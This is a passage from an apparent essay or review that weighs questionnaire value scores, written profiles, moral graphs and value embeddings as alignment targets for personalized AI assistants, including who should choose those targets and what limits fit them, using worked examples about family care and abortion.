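Suppose reply A scores 2 and 1 on two dimensions, and reply B scores 1 and 3. If Marta's weights are 1 and -0.5, A is worth 1.5 to her and B is worth -0.5, so she prefers A. If her brother's weights are 0.5 and 1, A is worth 2 to him and B is worth 3.5, so he prefers B. Training adjusts the scores and weights until they reproduce as many recorded choices as possible, and the developer adds dimensions as long as this improves predictions of new choices.

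This approach selects dimensions for their predictive power, which is what the fifth premise requires. But the dimensions are unnamed, and the choice of axes is partly arbitrary, as in factor analysis. So Marta could not sensibly adjust her weights until someone worked out what the dimensions meant. Even a model with only two or three dimensions would support a moral taxonomy only if those dimensions matched the taxonomy's categories.

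Sorensen and colleagues also tested how few types of people are enough to predict everyone's ratings. Their software chose the two, four or eight of 100 written profiles that best predicted the ratings when each person was assigned the best-fitting profile. The table shows how much of the usable information in the examples each set preserved.

| | OpinionQA | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
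| Two types | 56% | -5% | 60% |
| Four types | 69% | 37% | 88% |
| Eight types | 77% | 46% | 93% |
| A separate profile for each person | 74% | 76% | 71% |

A handful of types captured much of the information about political opinions and toxicity judgments, but for hate speech even eight types lost more than half of it. The number of types needed may therefore depend on the kind of judgment. We also can't infer the number of dimensions from the number of types, since eight types could be eight points on a single line.

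On toxicity, eight shared profiles predicted people's ratings better than a separate profile for each person. This suggests that the individual profiles lost information because the model inferred people's values badly, not because sentences are a poor format. Choosing the shared profile that best fits a person's ratings avoids some of those errors.

The types don't look much like moral foundations. On OpinionQA, the two types mostly separated liberals from conservatives, although the profile writer had no access to people's stated ideology. That fits the differences between liberals and conservatives on the foundations, but it also fits other accounts of American politics. People in the two toxicity types differed mainly in how easily a conversation offended them. The care foundation might explain part of this difference, but so might views about free expression or familiarity with rude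 websites. The four-type version cut across demographic groups.

The types' descriptions also don't reliably show how the types differ. Both toxicity profiles include a preference for judging intentions over effects, so that preference can't explain why the two groups disagree. The appendix prints the same toxicity descriptions under OpinionQA and hate speech, apparently by mistake, which makes it hard to compare the OpinionQA and hate speech types with any taxonomy in detail.

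### From predicted answers to a useful assistant

All of these results concern fixed choices, but Marta's assistant has to write advice. Sorensen and colleagues ran one small test with free text, in which a model predicted how people in the UK had justified their opinions. Examples of a person's earlier justifications helped, but neither demographics nor written profiles made a significant difference. This is weak evidence against profiles, because the dataset had only 259 people and the examples also revealed each person's writing style.

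The dataset closest to personalizing an assistant recorded which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Predictions were right 56.6% of the time with no information about the person and 60.4% with a written profile, but each figure had a margin of error of almost two percentage points. With eight examples, predictions were right 58.0% of the time, with a still larger margin of error. With only about six choices per person, the data were too sparse to show which approach was best.

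Neither study had people use an assistant set to their own questionnaire scores and judge its advice. Kim and colleagues say that VALUEFLOW doesn't yet include personalization at scale. Sorensen and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well people feel their profiles represent them. A user study could give some people an assistant with their own profile and others an assistant with a stranger's, without telling them which they had. If people couldn't tell the difference, a small gain in predicting survey answers would be of little use to them.

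Eight of Marta's past judgments might predict her next one better than her six scores, but they give her no simple way to ask for a less deferential assistant. She could do that by editing a written profile. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether changes in a profile's wording had sensible effects. They gave Gemini a question, two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, and asked which profile went with which set. Gemini was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so smaller edits may have less obvious effects.

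After Marta edits her profile, it may predict her past judgments less accurately. Sorensen and colleagues compare this editing to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and one's judgments of particular cases until they fit together. If Marta reads in her profile that she puts her parents' wishes before her own health and decides she no longer wants to, her old judgments are the wrong standard for the new profile.

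## Moral disagreement that scores leave out

By editing her six scores, Marta can ask for less deference or for more concern with equal shares. She can't use them to say that she would never move her father against his will, or that she thinks it wrong to eat animals, and someone with the same six scores might think neither. This is the starting point of the flattening objection to value targets:

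1. Two people with the same profile can disagree about a moral question.
2. An assistant that knows only their profile must treat them alike, so on that question it serves at most one of them.
3. A sufficient target would let the assistant serve both.
4. So the profile is not a sufficient target.

People with the same profile can disagree. Some of that disagreement is noise, which no target should try to track, so the objection holds only if some disagreements persist after reflection.

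Whether the assistant can serve both users depends on what else it knows and does. It could set out the reasons on each side, as in Overton pluralism. That would be of some use to both, but it wouldn't give a user advice from within her own outlook if she wanted that. The assistant could also learn a good deal from the conversation, for instance when a user mentions her church, but then it would be relying on information that isn't in the scores.

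The weakest part of the argument is its standard of sufficiency. If a target must never fail anyone, only a full list of a person's judgments is sufficient, and the objection applies equally to written profiles. A fairer test is how often people with the same profile disagree, and about what. If a share $p$ of them takes one side of a question, two picked at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 2% when 99% take the same side, 18% when 90% do and 48% when 60% do. An assistant that always sides with the majority fails 1%, 10% and 40% of them, respectively. The objection therefore hardly matters for questions on which nearly everyone with the same profile agrees, but it is serious for questions on which they are closely split.

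### What a score doesn't record

A purity score measures how much a person cares about purity, but not which acts they consider impure. The best-known example comes from the 1980s, when the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in India to judge a list of acts. Some broke rules particular to India, such as a widow eating fish, while others would be familiar anywhere, such as a father breaking a promise to his son. Indian respondents judged many breaches of custom more serious than breaches that Western psychologists would have called moral. The research also recorded the Brahmin rule against a son eating meat or cutting his hair soon after his father's death, which Atari and colleagues link to purity practices concerning "death pollution".

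Suppose a Brahmin in India and a Catholic in Poland both score 4.5 on purity, and each asks an assistant to plan the family's meals for the week after their father's funeral. The Brahmin needs a menu without meat, while the Catholic would find a warning about chicken bizarre. None of the MFQ-2's purity statements is about death or meat, so the assistant can't infer this difference from their scores. Knowing each user's religion would help a great deal, but it could also lead the assistant to assume that every Brahmin needs a meatless menu.

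People also disagree about whether an offensive act is a moral matter. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about acts with no victim, such as cleaning one's toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities saw these acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal preference. Most of the others, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally. Two people could be equally loyal to their country and still differ on this, so a loyalty score alone wouldn't determine whether an assistant should call the flag story tasteless or wrong.

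A care score leaves out who falls within a person's moral concern. None of the MFQ-2's six care statements mentions animals, so a vegan and a dairy farmer can both score 4.8. If both run school canteens and ask an AI assistant for a cheap, nourishing menu, the vegan will think a suggestion of chicken ignores most of the suffering involved.

The scores also leave out factual beliefs. Two people may value equality to the same degree and disagree about the minimum wage because one expects a rise to lift poor families' incomes and the other expects it to put poor workers out of a job. This omission is partly a merit, because an assistant should answer a question about wages and jobs from the evidence. If its target included each user's economic beliefs, it would be more likely to repeat the user's mistakes.

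Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem, because a weight can't represent them. Suppose a developer turns scores into advice by adding up weighted considerations, with killing a patient counting 100 against an option and each hour of agony avoided counting 1 in favour. At 101 hours, the sum favours killing the patient. Raising the weight to 1,000 only moves that point to 1,001 hours. For a doctor who believes that she must never kill a patient, no number of hours would justify it. An infinite weight doesn't describe her view either, because then a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal side effect would outweigh any benefit, and she could never prescribe a drug that carried such a risk. Her rule excludes killing before she weighs the remaining options. A person who ticks 5 on a questionnaire is reporting that a statement describes her extremely well, not that she allows no exceptions.

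Finally, the same fact can be a reason for an action in one context and against it in another. If a man is your cousin, that is a reason to lend him money, but many people would say it is a reason not to hire him for a city council job. Someone with the same loyalty score as them may think the cousin should get both the loan and the job. A developer could raise or lower the assistant's loyalty score, but this would make the assistant more or less favourable to the cousin in both situations.

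### A worked case: abortion

Agnes and Dina, two hypothetical users, gave the same rating to each of the 36 statements in the MFQ-2, so their six scores also match. Each has a friend who has two children and is ten weeks pregnant after her contraception failed. Each friend asks whether it would be wrong to have an abortion. Agnes thinks it would be, and Dina thinks it would not.

| Foundation | Score of both | How Agnes applies it | How Dina applies it |
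|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.7 | The embryo would lose its whole life | The pregnancy would cause the woman great distress |
| Equality | 3.3 | An unborn human counts as much as a born one | Women need control over pregnancy to live as equals |
| Proportionality | 3.5 | People should accept the consequences of their choices | A failed contraceptive doesn't deserve so heavy a burden |
| Loyalty | 3.2 | The embryo is already one of the family | Her friend's first duty is to the children she has |
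| Authority | 3.3 | Agnes trusts her church | Dina trusts her doctor |
| Purity | 3.0 | Human life is sacred | A woman's body is inviolable |

Some of these applications go beyond what the questionnaire covers, since its equality statements are about money and other resources. Still, neither woman is misusing her values. They disagree mainly because Agnes believes that an embryo has the same moral status as a child, while Dina believes that at ten weeks it has hardly any.

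A simple formula shows why adjusting the scores can't capture this. Let $c$ be a person's care score, $m$ the moral status that she gives the embryo (from 0 to 1), $h_e$ the loss to the embryo and $h_w$ the burden on the woman. The case against abortion, as far as care is concerned, is

$$A = c\,(m\,h_e - h_w).$$

Suppose we give the embryo's loss an invented value of 10 and the woman's burden an invented value of 4. Agnes sets $m$ at 1 and gets $6c$, while Dina sets it at 0.1 and gets $-3c$. At their shared care score of 4.7, the results are 28.2 and -14.1. If both women raise their care score to 5, the results move further apart, to 30 and -15. Both women could sincerely tell their assistants that they want more compassion, and the change would make each more certain that the other is wrong.

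The formula also overstates how much the scores explain, because it assumes that Agnes weighs the woman's burden against the embryo's life. If she thinks that killing an innocent human is always wrong, no value of $h_w$ would change her verdict.

The case shows that two people with identical profiles can reach opposite verdicts, but not how often this happens. Foundation scores help predict people's positions on "culture war" issues, so two people with the same profile should agree more often than two people picked at random. Researchers could measure how much more often by matching survey respondents on all six scores and comparing their views on abortion.

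### Counting profiles and answers

Critics can also make the objection with arithmetic. Six scores at five levels each allow $5^6$, or 15,625, different profiles. Thirty yes-or-no moral questions allow $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824, patterns of answers. If every pattern occurred, each profile would correspond to almost 69,000 patterns on average.

This proves little on its own, because people's answers to different questions correlate. If all thirty questions lay on a single left–right scale, and each person said yes up to some point and no after it, only 31 patterns would occur, and a single score would identify each person's pattern.

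The figure of 15,625 also depends on rounding. An MFQ-2 foundation score is the average of six ratings, so it can take 25 values between 1 and 5, and six such scores allow about 244 million profiles. Someone could write the thirty answers as one thirty-digit binary number. It would preserve every answer, but Marta couldn't read it as a measure of anything or sensibly ask for a little more of it.

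A more useful measure is how much people with the same profile still disagree. Suppose that for each of the thirty questions, 90% of the people with a given profile give the same answer. This is generous, because value profiles have so far predicted individual judgments only modestly. Two of these people would still disagree on an average of 5.4 questions. If their departures from the majority were independent across questions, they would agree on all thirty only about 0.3% of the time. Correlated departures would make complete agreement more common, but the average number of disagreements would still be 5.4.

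### Moral graphs

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose replacing short lists of values with a "moral graph". They argue that words such as "freedom" or "authenticity" aren't very informative. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers important in themselves. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and intimate. Only intimacy reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

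On this definition, the word "honesty" covers several values. One person who wants to be honest pays attention to how strong the evidence is for what they say. Another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand, and a third notices whether the words feel true to who they are. All three might agree equally strongly that honesty is important.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method on 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation:

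1. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6th had used.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and asked about relevant choices in the participant's own life. It summarized the result on a "values card" with a title and a list of things to attend to.
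3. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the people in the stories had become wiser.
4. Where a majority agreed that they had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress.
5. An algorithm called PageRank, which search engines have used to rank web pages, picked the leading values for each context. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly themselves.

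The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. There is also encouraging but thin evidence that the method gave weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. In the 60 interviews where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the value they most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The evidence is thin because only 22% of those interviews, or about 13, produced that value.

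A moral graph handles context much better than six scores do, because every arrow has a context attached, but it is less good at representing the disagreement between Agnes and Dina. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a values card, even people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". One card from the study is about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience, and another is about encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A chatbot could follow both, and Agnes and Dina might well agree on both cards.

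But when Agnes says "abortion is murder", she is stating what she believes about the act, not using a slogan for a different value. The interview turns a dispute over whether abortion is wrong into a discussion of how to treat a frightened girl, on which people agree more easily. Klingefjord and colleagues consider most value conflicts illusory, and they leave the roughly 4% they can't resolve out of the graph. That may be a good way to decide how one chatbot should talk to everybody, but it doesn't give Agnes an assistant that shares her view.

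Building the graph also takes more work than scoring a questionnaire. The median participant needed 15 minutes, and the interviews and stories used about 35,000 tokens (word fragments) of model text per person. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may come from persuasive writing, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They hadn't yet tested whether people prefer a model trained on the graph.

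### Thousands of named values

A developer could instead use a much longer list of values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in conversations between users and Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the values the assistant expressed in each one. Nearly all the conversations came from the Claude 3.5 generation of models, so how often each value appears may differ for current models.

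The result was a list of 3,307 values. A few were very common, such as helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. Three-quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time, which would be at most about 120 conversations each. These rare values include "filial piety", which is closer to Marta's problem than anything in the MFQ-2. The list also separates meanings that a shorter list would merge. "Patient autonomy" in healthcare comes with ethical limits, "team autonomy" at work is about performance, and "learner autonomy" is about a student's development.

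The full list is too long to use as a target. At ten seconds per value, Marta would need more than nine hours to rate it, and most of her answers would never affect a conversation. To avoid having thousands of disconnected values, Huang and colleagues grouped theirs into 266 clusters, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal. But five categories are again a short list, and Marta's assistant would learn very little about her father from the label "epistemic".

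The list also describes what Claude expressed at work, which is why professionalism and thoroughness are so prominent in it. Huang and colleagues collected 2,483 values from users too, but only those that users stated outright. A longer list of names doesn't solve every problem, since Agnes and Dina would both tick "protecting the vulnerable".

### Values as unnamed coordinates

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that schemes with six, ten or 19 dimensions will probably give an incomplete picture of a model's values. Their alternative, UniVaR, is an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They compiled 87 values from earlier surveys and theories and had language models write questions about each. They checked, paraphrased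 and translated the questions, then collected about a million question-answer pairs from 15 models in 25 languages. They translated everything back into English to reduce linguistic differences, then trained the network to give similar numbers to different answers that came from the same model in the same original language.

To test UniVaR, researchers used its numbers to identify which combination of model and language had produced an answer. Comparing each answer with the most similar known ones identified the right combination about 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose embedding and less than 1% for guessing. *CALM* (2026), which uses UniVaR for comparison, reports that UniVaR was 16–22% accurate on four sets of value questions.

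UniVaR's advantage was much smaller in a second test, in which the researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. UniVaR scored 18.7%, compared with 11.8% for the best general-purpose embedding. General-purpose embeddings therefore contain much of the information needed to tell the models apart. Some of that information may be style that survives translation, since any consistent difference between models helps identify them, even if it is unrelated to values.

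The larger difficulty with using these numbers as a value target is that they aren't labeled. A developer could check whether two models resemble each other, but Marta couldn't find the number for deference to parents and turn it down. UniVaR also describes models in particular languages, not individual people. Before using it to set Agnes's assistant, someone would have to show that the distances between models are meaningful for users.

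### Specific values under broad ones

A hierarchy is a compromise between having six scores and having thousands. Marta could give authority a single score of 4.5, or she could score parents at 5, employers at 3 and politicians at 2. Any specific value she didn't set would default to the broad score.

Kim and colleagues built a hierarchy into the part of VALUEFLOW that reads values from text. They warn that without one, models confuse related values such as fairness and equality. To place a text, seven language models vote on the best broad category, then the best subcategory, and so on down the hierarchy. A choice stands if at least five models agree or if it leads by two votes, and people settle the rest. Kim and colleagues also drew up 158 duties, 142 values and 107 rights in plain language for users to choose from.

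Yet they used only the broad values to score models and to run their main steering experiments. They accept that some of these values overlap, because broad values are easier for people to understand and control. It remains to be seen whether models can follow the extra detail. Models had trouble with five broad targets at once, so a tree with fifty settings might not work well. Marta could use the tree to distinguish her parents from her boss, but it would still consist of scores, so she couldn't use it to rule out an option altogether.

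### Replies to the objection

Supporters of MFT can answer that it never claimed to describe complete moralities. Atari and colleagues say only that cultures build their moralities on the foundations, and the Brahmin rule is one of their own examples. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the scores as a target, because Marta wants advice that fits the morality she ended up with. The more a culture or a person builds on the shared concerns, the less of the resulting morality the scores determine.

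Another answer is that any usable target has to leave out detail. Even a moral graph of 85 values omits most of what 500 people think, and a complete record of Marta's judgments would be too long for her to check. Ye and colleagues began with many specific values drawn from models' text and ended with five factors, so even researchers who start from detail may give most of it up. This is enough to reject the strict version of the objection, that a target must never fail anyone.

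However, the six scores leave out important disagreements. People with the same profile can differ on abortion, assisted dying, the treatment of animals and religious duties, and many would mind a great deal if an assistant assumed the wrong view. A profile could be right about most of Agnes's questions and still be useless on the one she cares about most.

The most promising answer is to keep the scores and let each person add a few sentences. Agnes could write that a human embryo has the same right to life as a child, and Dina that an embryo at ten weeks has almost no moral claim. One sentence from each would distinguish them, which all 36 MFQ-2 statements fail to do. Marta could write, "Never suggest moving my father against his will." If the developer lets sentences override scores wherever they apply, Marta's sentence works as a prohibition, and the scores still guide the rest of the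 advice.

This works only while the sentences are few and specific. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many of the written principles some companies use to train models are vague, and that several may apply at once with nothing to show which takes priority. Marta's additions could have the same problem. If she also writes that her father's safety comes first, her sentences won't settle what the assistant should suggest when he refuses to leave a house where he keeps falling.

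Agnes may also not think of the right sentence until after she has received bad advice. Developers could reduce this problem by finding the questions that most evenly divide people with the same profile and having the assistant ask about those before it gives advice. But the extra detail would make the stored profile more sensitive. A sentence about abortion reveals far more about her than a purity score of 3.0, and in some countries she might not want a company to keep it.

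## Whose scores an AI system should aim at

Even if Marta's six scores, with a few sentences added, described her outlook perfectly, it wouldn't follow that her assistant should aim at them. Her score of 4.5 on authority is a fact about her, whereas a target is a standard for what the assistant ought to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that nobody can work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken.

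### From a description to a target

The step from one to the other needs an extra premise, which is the second line here:

1. Marta scores 4.5 on authority.
2. Marta endorses being served by an assistant with her own scores, or a fair procedure selects those scores for it.
3. So, unless this would wrong somebody else, her assistant should aim at 4.5.

It makes sense for a personal assistant to aim at the values its user endorses, and for a system that many people share to aim at values chosen by a fair procedure. But people's answers to a questionnaire don't show which of their values they endorse. Someone may value obedience because she grew up with a strict father, and wish she valued it less. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive ones.

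Marta may also be happy with her outlook and still want an assistant with a different one to argue the other side. Liscio and colleagues consider it legitimate for a model either to mirror its user's values or to express contrasting ones, and they cite evidence that hearing opposing reasons can soften people's views of ideological opponents.

There is some evidence that people's scores on values questionnaires differ from the settings they choose for those values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people reorder their own Twitter/X feeds with a slider for each of the 19 Schwartz values. Among the 47 participants who could move all the sliders, the settings correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.39 on average, so each accounts for about 15% of the variance in the other.

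Noise explains some of the gap, and so does the difference between holding a value and wanting to read about it. Someone who cares about security may not want a feed full of stories about burglaries. But a developer who used the questionnaire scores to set the feed would have got many people's wishes wrong, and the same could happen with an adviser.

### Fair principles under disagreement

People who share an AI system will endorse different targets for it. Gabriel doubts that finding the true moral theory would solve this, because reasonable people would still disagree, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He instead looks for fair ways to choose principles, and discusses three.

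One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different outlooks accept for their own reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. The last is social choice, which covers both adding up individual views and deciding by discussion and voting.

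If half of a population cares a lot about purity and half cares very little, there is no overlapping consensus on a purity score, though both halves might still accept a right to follow one's own religious practices. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which half she belongs to, has good reason to reject any single score and let people set their own. So overlapping consensus and the veil of ignorance seem better for deciding who should set a score than for deciding what it should be. A vote could produce a score, but the majority might be as small as one vote.

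Gabriel acknowledges the difficulties. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. Private companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America had little representation. Scores can hide disagreement even better than words can, as Agnes and Dina's identical profiles showed.

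### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what its user wants, and is wary of carrying preferences over from one context to another. It accepts that some choices have no clearly best answer and leaves them to the user. It also allows for the user's values to change and respects other people's values.

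On this view, Marta's scores are information about her rather than a target. A good social worker notices that her client gives weight to her father's wishes and helps the client think about what they require, without becoming more deferential herself. An assistant could use the 4.5 in the same way.

This picture is attractive and avoids some of the trouble with converting questionnaire scores into behaviour, but its ideal of a good assistant isn't neutral. Leaving hard choices to the user reflects a particular view of authority, and someone who thinks an adviser should remind people of their duties will find such an assistant evasive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and don't claim to settle the ideal themselves.

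They also consider what happens if negotiation fails. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own. They hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards for systems that do affect outsiders, where disagreement is more dangerous. Personal scores therefore fit naturally in matters where the user bears most of the consequences. Marta's question is harder because her father bears many of them.

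### Four targets for a divided population

Suppose that, on a purity scale from 1 to 7, half a population scores 2 and the other half scores 6. A developer could choose among four kinds of target.

| Target | What a user gets | Average gap from the user's own score | Form of pluralism | Must scores be comparable between people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 4 | The same middling outlook as everyone else | 2 | None of the three | Yes |
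| One point per user | 2 or 6, whichever is theirs | 0 | Steerable | Yes, if one rule turns everyone's questionnaire into behaviour; much less if users adjust the result themselves |
| A spread matching the population | 2 half of the time and 6 the other half | 2 | Distributional | Yes |
| A permitted range, 2 to 6 | One reply that covers the range, or a point they pick within it | 0 if they pick their own score | Overton, or steerable within limits | Yes, because the limits must mean the same for everyone |

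Nobody in this population has the outlook that a score of 4 represents. People who score 2 would probably say that an unmarried couple may live together, and people who score 6 would probably say that it is wrong. A model that scores 4 might call it slightly wrong, and everyone would disagree with it.

The mean also isn't the only sensible summary of the scores. It is the target with the smallest average squared gap. If the developer uses plain gaps, as the training method BaseAlign does, then for any target $t$ from 2 to 6 the average gap is

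$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t - 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - t) = 2,$$

so 2, 3, 4 and 6 are all equally good. If the split were 51% at 2 and 49% at 6, the best target by this measure would be exactly 2, four points away from nearly half the population. A developer who announces "the population's score" has therefore made a choice about how to count errors, and that choice can decide which half gets its way.

An average of people's scores is easiest to defend when one decision must apply to everybody and the options differ by degree. If an AI system picks programmes for the only television in a hospital waiting room, something moderately cautious may be the best it can do.

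A matching spread would suit a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents. It is a poor way to give advice, since each user has a 50% chance of getting an answer that reflects the other half's score. The average gap between the model's score and the user's is the same as when the model aims at the mean, but the average squared gap is twice as large (8 instead of 4).

A reply that covers the whole range of views would serve a student who asks what people think about cohabitation. For someone who wants advice from within her own outlook, a separate target point for each user is the obvious choice, but everyone may then hear their own views repeated back. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this worry about feeds, and it seems at least as serious for an assistant that people consult about moral questions.

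### Limits on what a user may ask for

Some models will express contempt for other people's welfare when prompted to, so a developer who offers one point per user has to decide which points to offer. Three users might set care to 1 for different reasons. One is writing a novel with a cold narrator, another is tired of soothing phrases and wants blunt advice about her business, and the third wants to persuade his frail mother to sign over her house.

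A rule that care can't go below 3 would obstruct the first two but barely affect the third, who could leave care at 5 and describe his plan as a way to spare his mother some paperwork. A limit on conduct works better here. Whatever the scores are, the assistant shouldn't help him deceive her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this approach, allowing an assistant to promote its user's interests only as far as it avoids harming or endangering others. Gabriel also wants safeguards against imprudent requests, not only unethical ones.

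Limits on scores make more sense when one person sets the scores and another receives the replies. If a landlord sets care to 1 for a chatbot that answers his tenants, the tenants haven't agreed to that setting and may never learn of it. A minimum score would give them some protection, and an inspector could check the setting without reading thousands of conversations.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest basing the limits on what the general population wants. A platform could stop users from pushing a value beyond some percentile of those preferences, so that nobody could mute competing values completely. In the purity example, the 10th percentile is 2 and the 90th is 6, so a user who wanted 1 would get 2, and a user who wanted 7 would get 6.

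Percentile limits would keep users from drifting to extremes, but unusual scores can be harmless and common ones harmful. A hermit with a purity score of 7 endangers no one. If most of a population despised some minority, the limits would let an assistant share that contempt. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and concludes that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

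### Profiles assigned by country or group

If a developer knows only a user's country, that country's average profile is a weak guess at her scores, because people within a country differ. In Atari and colleagues' data, Nigerians averaged 0.4 points higher than Peruvians on authority. But if the scores in each country roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Peruvian will still score higher than a randomly chosen Nigerian about a third of the time. This estimate doesn't account for any doubt about whether the two averages are comparable.

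The purity example is worse. If every region has both people who score 2 and people who score 6, a profile based on nationality gives everyone a 4, which is wrong for all of them. Using a finer group, such as a religion, would improve the guess, but believers who differ from their group would then have to correct an assumption the assistant made from their name or the way they write.

National profiles still have some merit. Every model has some default outlook, and *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries which don't write down their own values will at best get the norms of the leading AI companies. The paper has publicly backed national models in mind and uses Denmark as its example. A Danish default may well be an improvement for a Dane who never changes the settings.

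But Beltoft and colleagues also stress that what people find harmful or respectful varies systematically with social position. A national average would therefore tend to override the same groups on one question after another. Gabriel adds that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. A group profile is easiest to defend as a starting point that users can see and change, and hardest to defend when a company applies it without telling users, because the people it misdescribes won't know there is anything to correct.

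### Who chooses the axes

The list of values limits what users can ask for, so choosing the list can matter more than any setting.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Schwartz's values because researchers have studied them widely, because the theory describes which values conflict, and because 19 sliders fit on a screen. They accept that other systems, including moral foundations theory, could also work, and that any predefined list may miss values that matter to a particular culture.

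Even the labels involve judgment. The researchers renamed several values, with help from a cultural psychologist, to make the sliders easier to understand. "Self-enhancement" became "personal growth", and "interpersonal conformity" became "respect". Users could read a definition beside each slider, but more people will probably want "respect" than "interpersonal conformity".

Using scores is also a choice. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He argues that a system that learns by maximizing a reward is easier to align with moral theories that add up good outcomes than with theories based on rights. A target made of scores has the same bias, since a scale can't represent a person's absolute prohibitions.

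The public could have a say in these decisions as well as in the settings. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control from alignment, partly by asking which design decisions are open to public input. If citizens can vote on the purity score but can't add a score for family, their control is narrow. However, Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the vote makes value-laden choices before anyone could have authorized them, and ask designers to be honest about who they are and what mandate they have.

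### What a stated profile makes possible

These objections also apply to learned rewards, where they are harder to see. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two datasets in which people chose the better of two replies. When principles such as honesty and kindness conflict, the raters must decide which comes first. The paper measures how they implicitly ranked the principles and argues that current methods give them too much leeway with too little scrutiny. A reward model then learns from those choices, though nobody has approved the ranking.

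People can object to a particular number in a stated profile. A patients' group could complain that a company lowered the care score from 4 to 3. A regulator could require at least 4 in any assistant that talks to patients, and Marta could refuse an update that raised her authority score. A learned reward has no such number for them to dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues similarly for written principles, because the public can understand and debate them more easily than the choices of paid raters.

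Knowing a model's target doesn't tell people exactly how it will behave, though. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and that many important choices show up only in a model's replies in use. Two models with the same published care score of 4 could give Marta very different advice. Publishing a target could even make things worse if people find the profile reassuring and stop checking. Critics need the target to see what the company was trying to do, and a sample of replies to see whether it succeeded.

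### Trials of user control and public deliberation

The feed experiments are the most direct test of letting people set their own value scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated every post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Users weighted the values with sliders that ran from -1 to 1, and a post's place in the feed depended on the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. For example, a post rated 6 on caring and 0 on every other value would score +6 for a user who set caring to 1, and -6 for a user who set it to -1.

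In the first experiment, 141 people saw their usual feed next to one ranked by a value that their questionnaire showed they held strongly. They correctly identified which was which 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. People seem to lose track of what their settings do once several of them interact, so giving Marta six scores to adjust could cause the same problem.

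When people built feeds with all 19 sliders, the order of posts was almost unrelated to the order the platform's algorithm had given them (the rank correlation was 0.06). Their feeds moved posts about the welfare of others up much more than posts about getting ahead. Each person took part in a single session, so it is unknown whether they would keep using these feeds. The experiments tested whether people could recognize their feed, not whether they preferred it, and all the participants lived in the United States.

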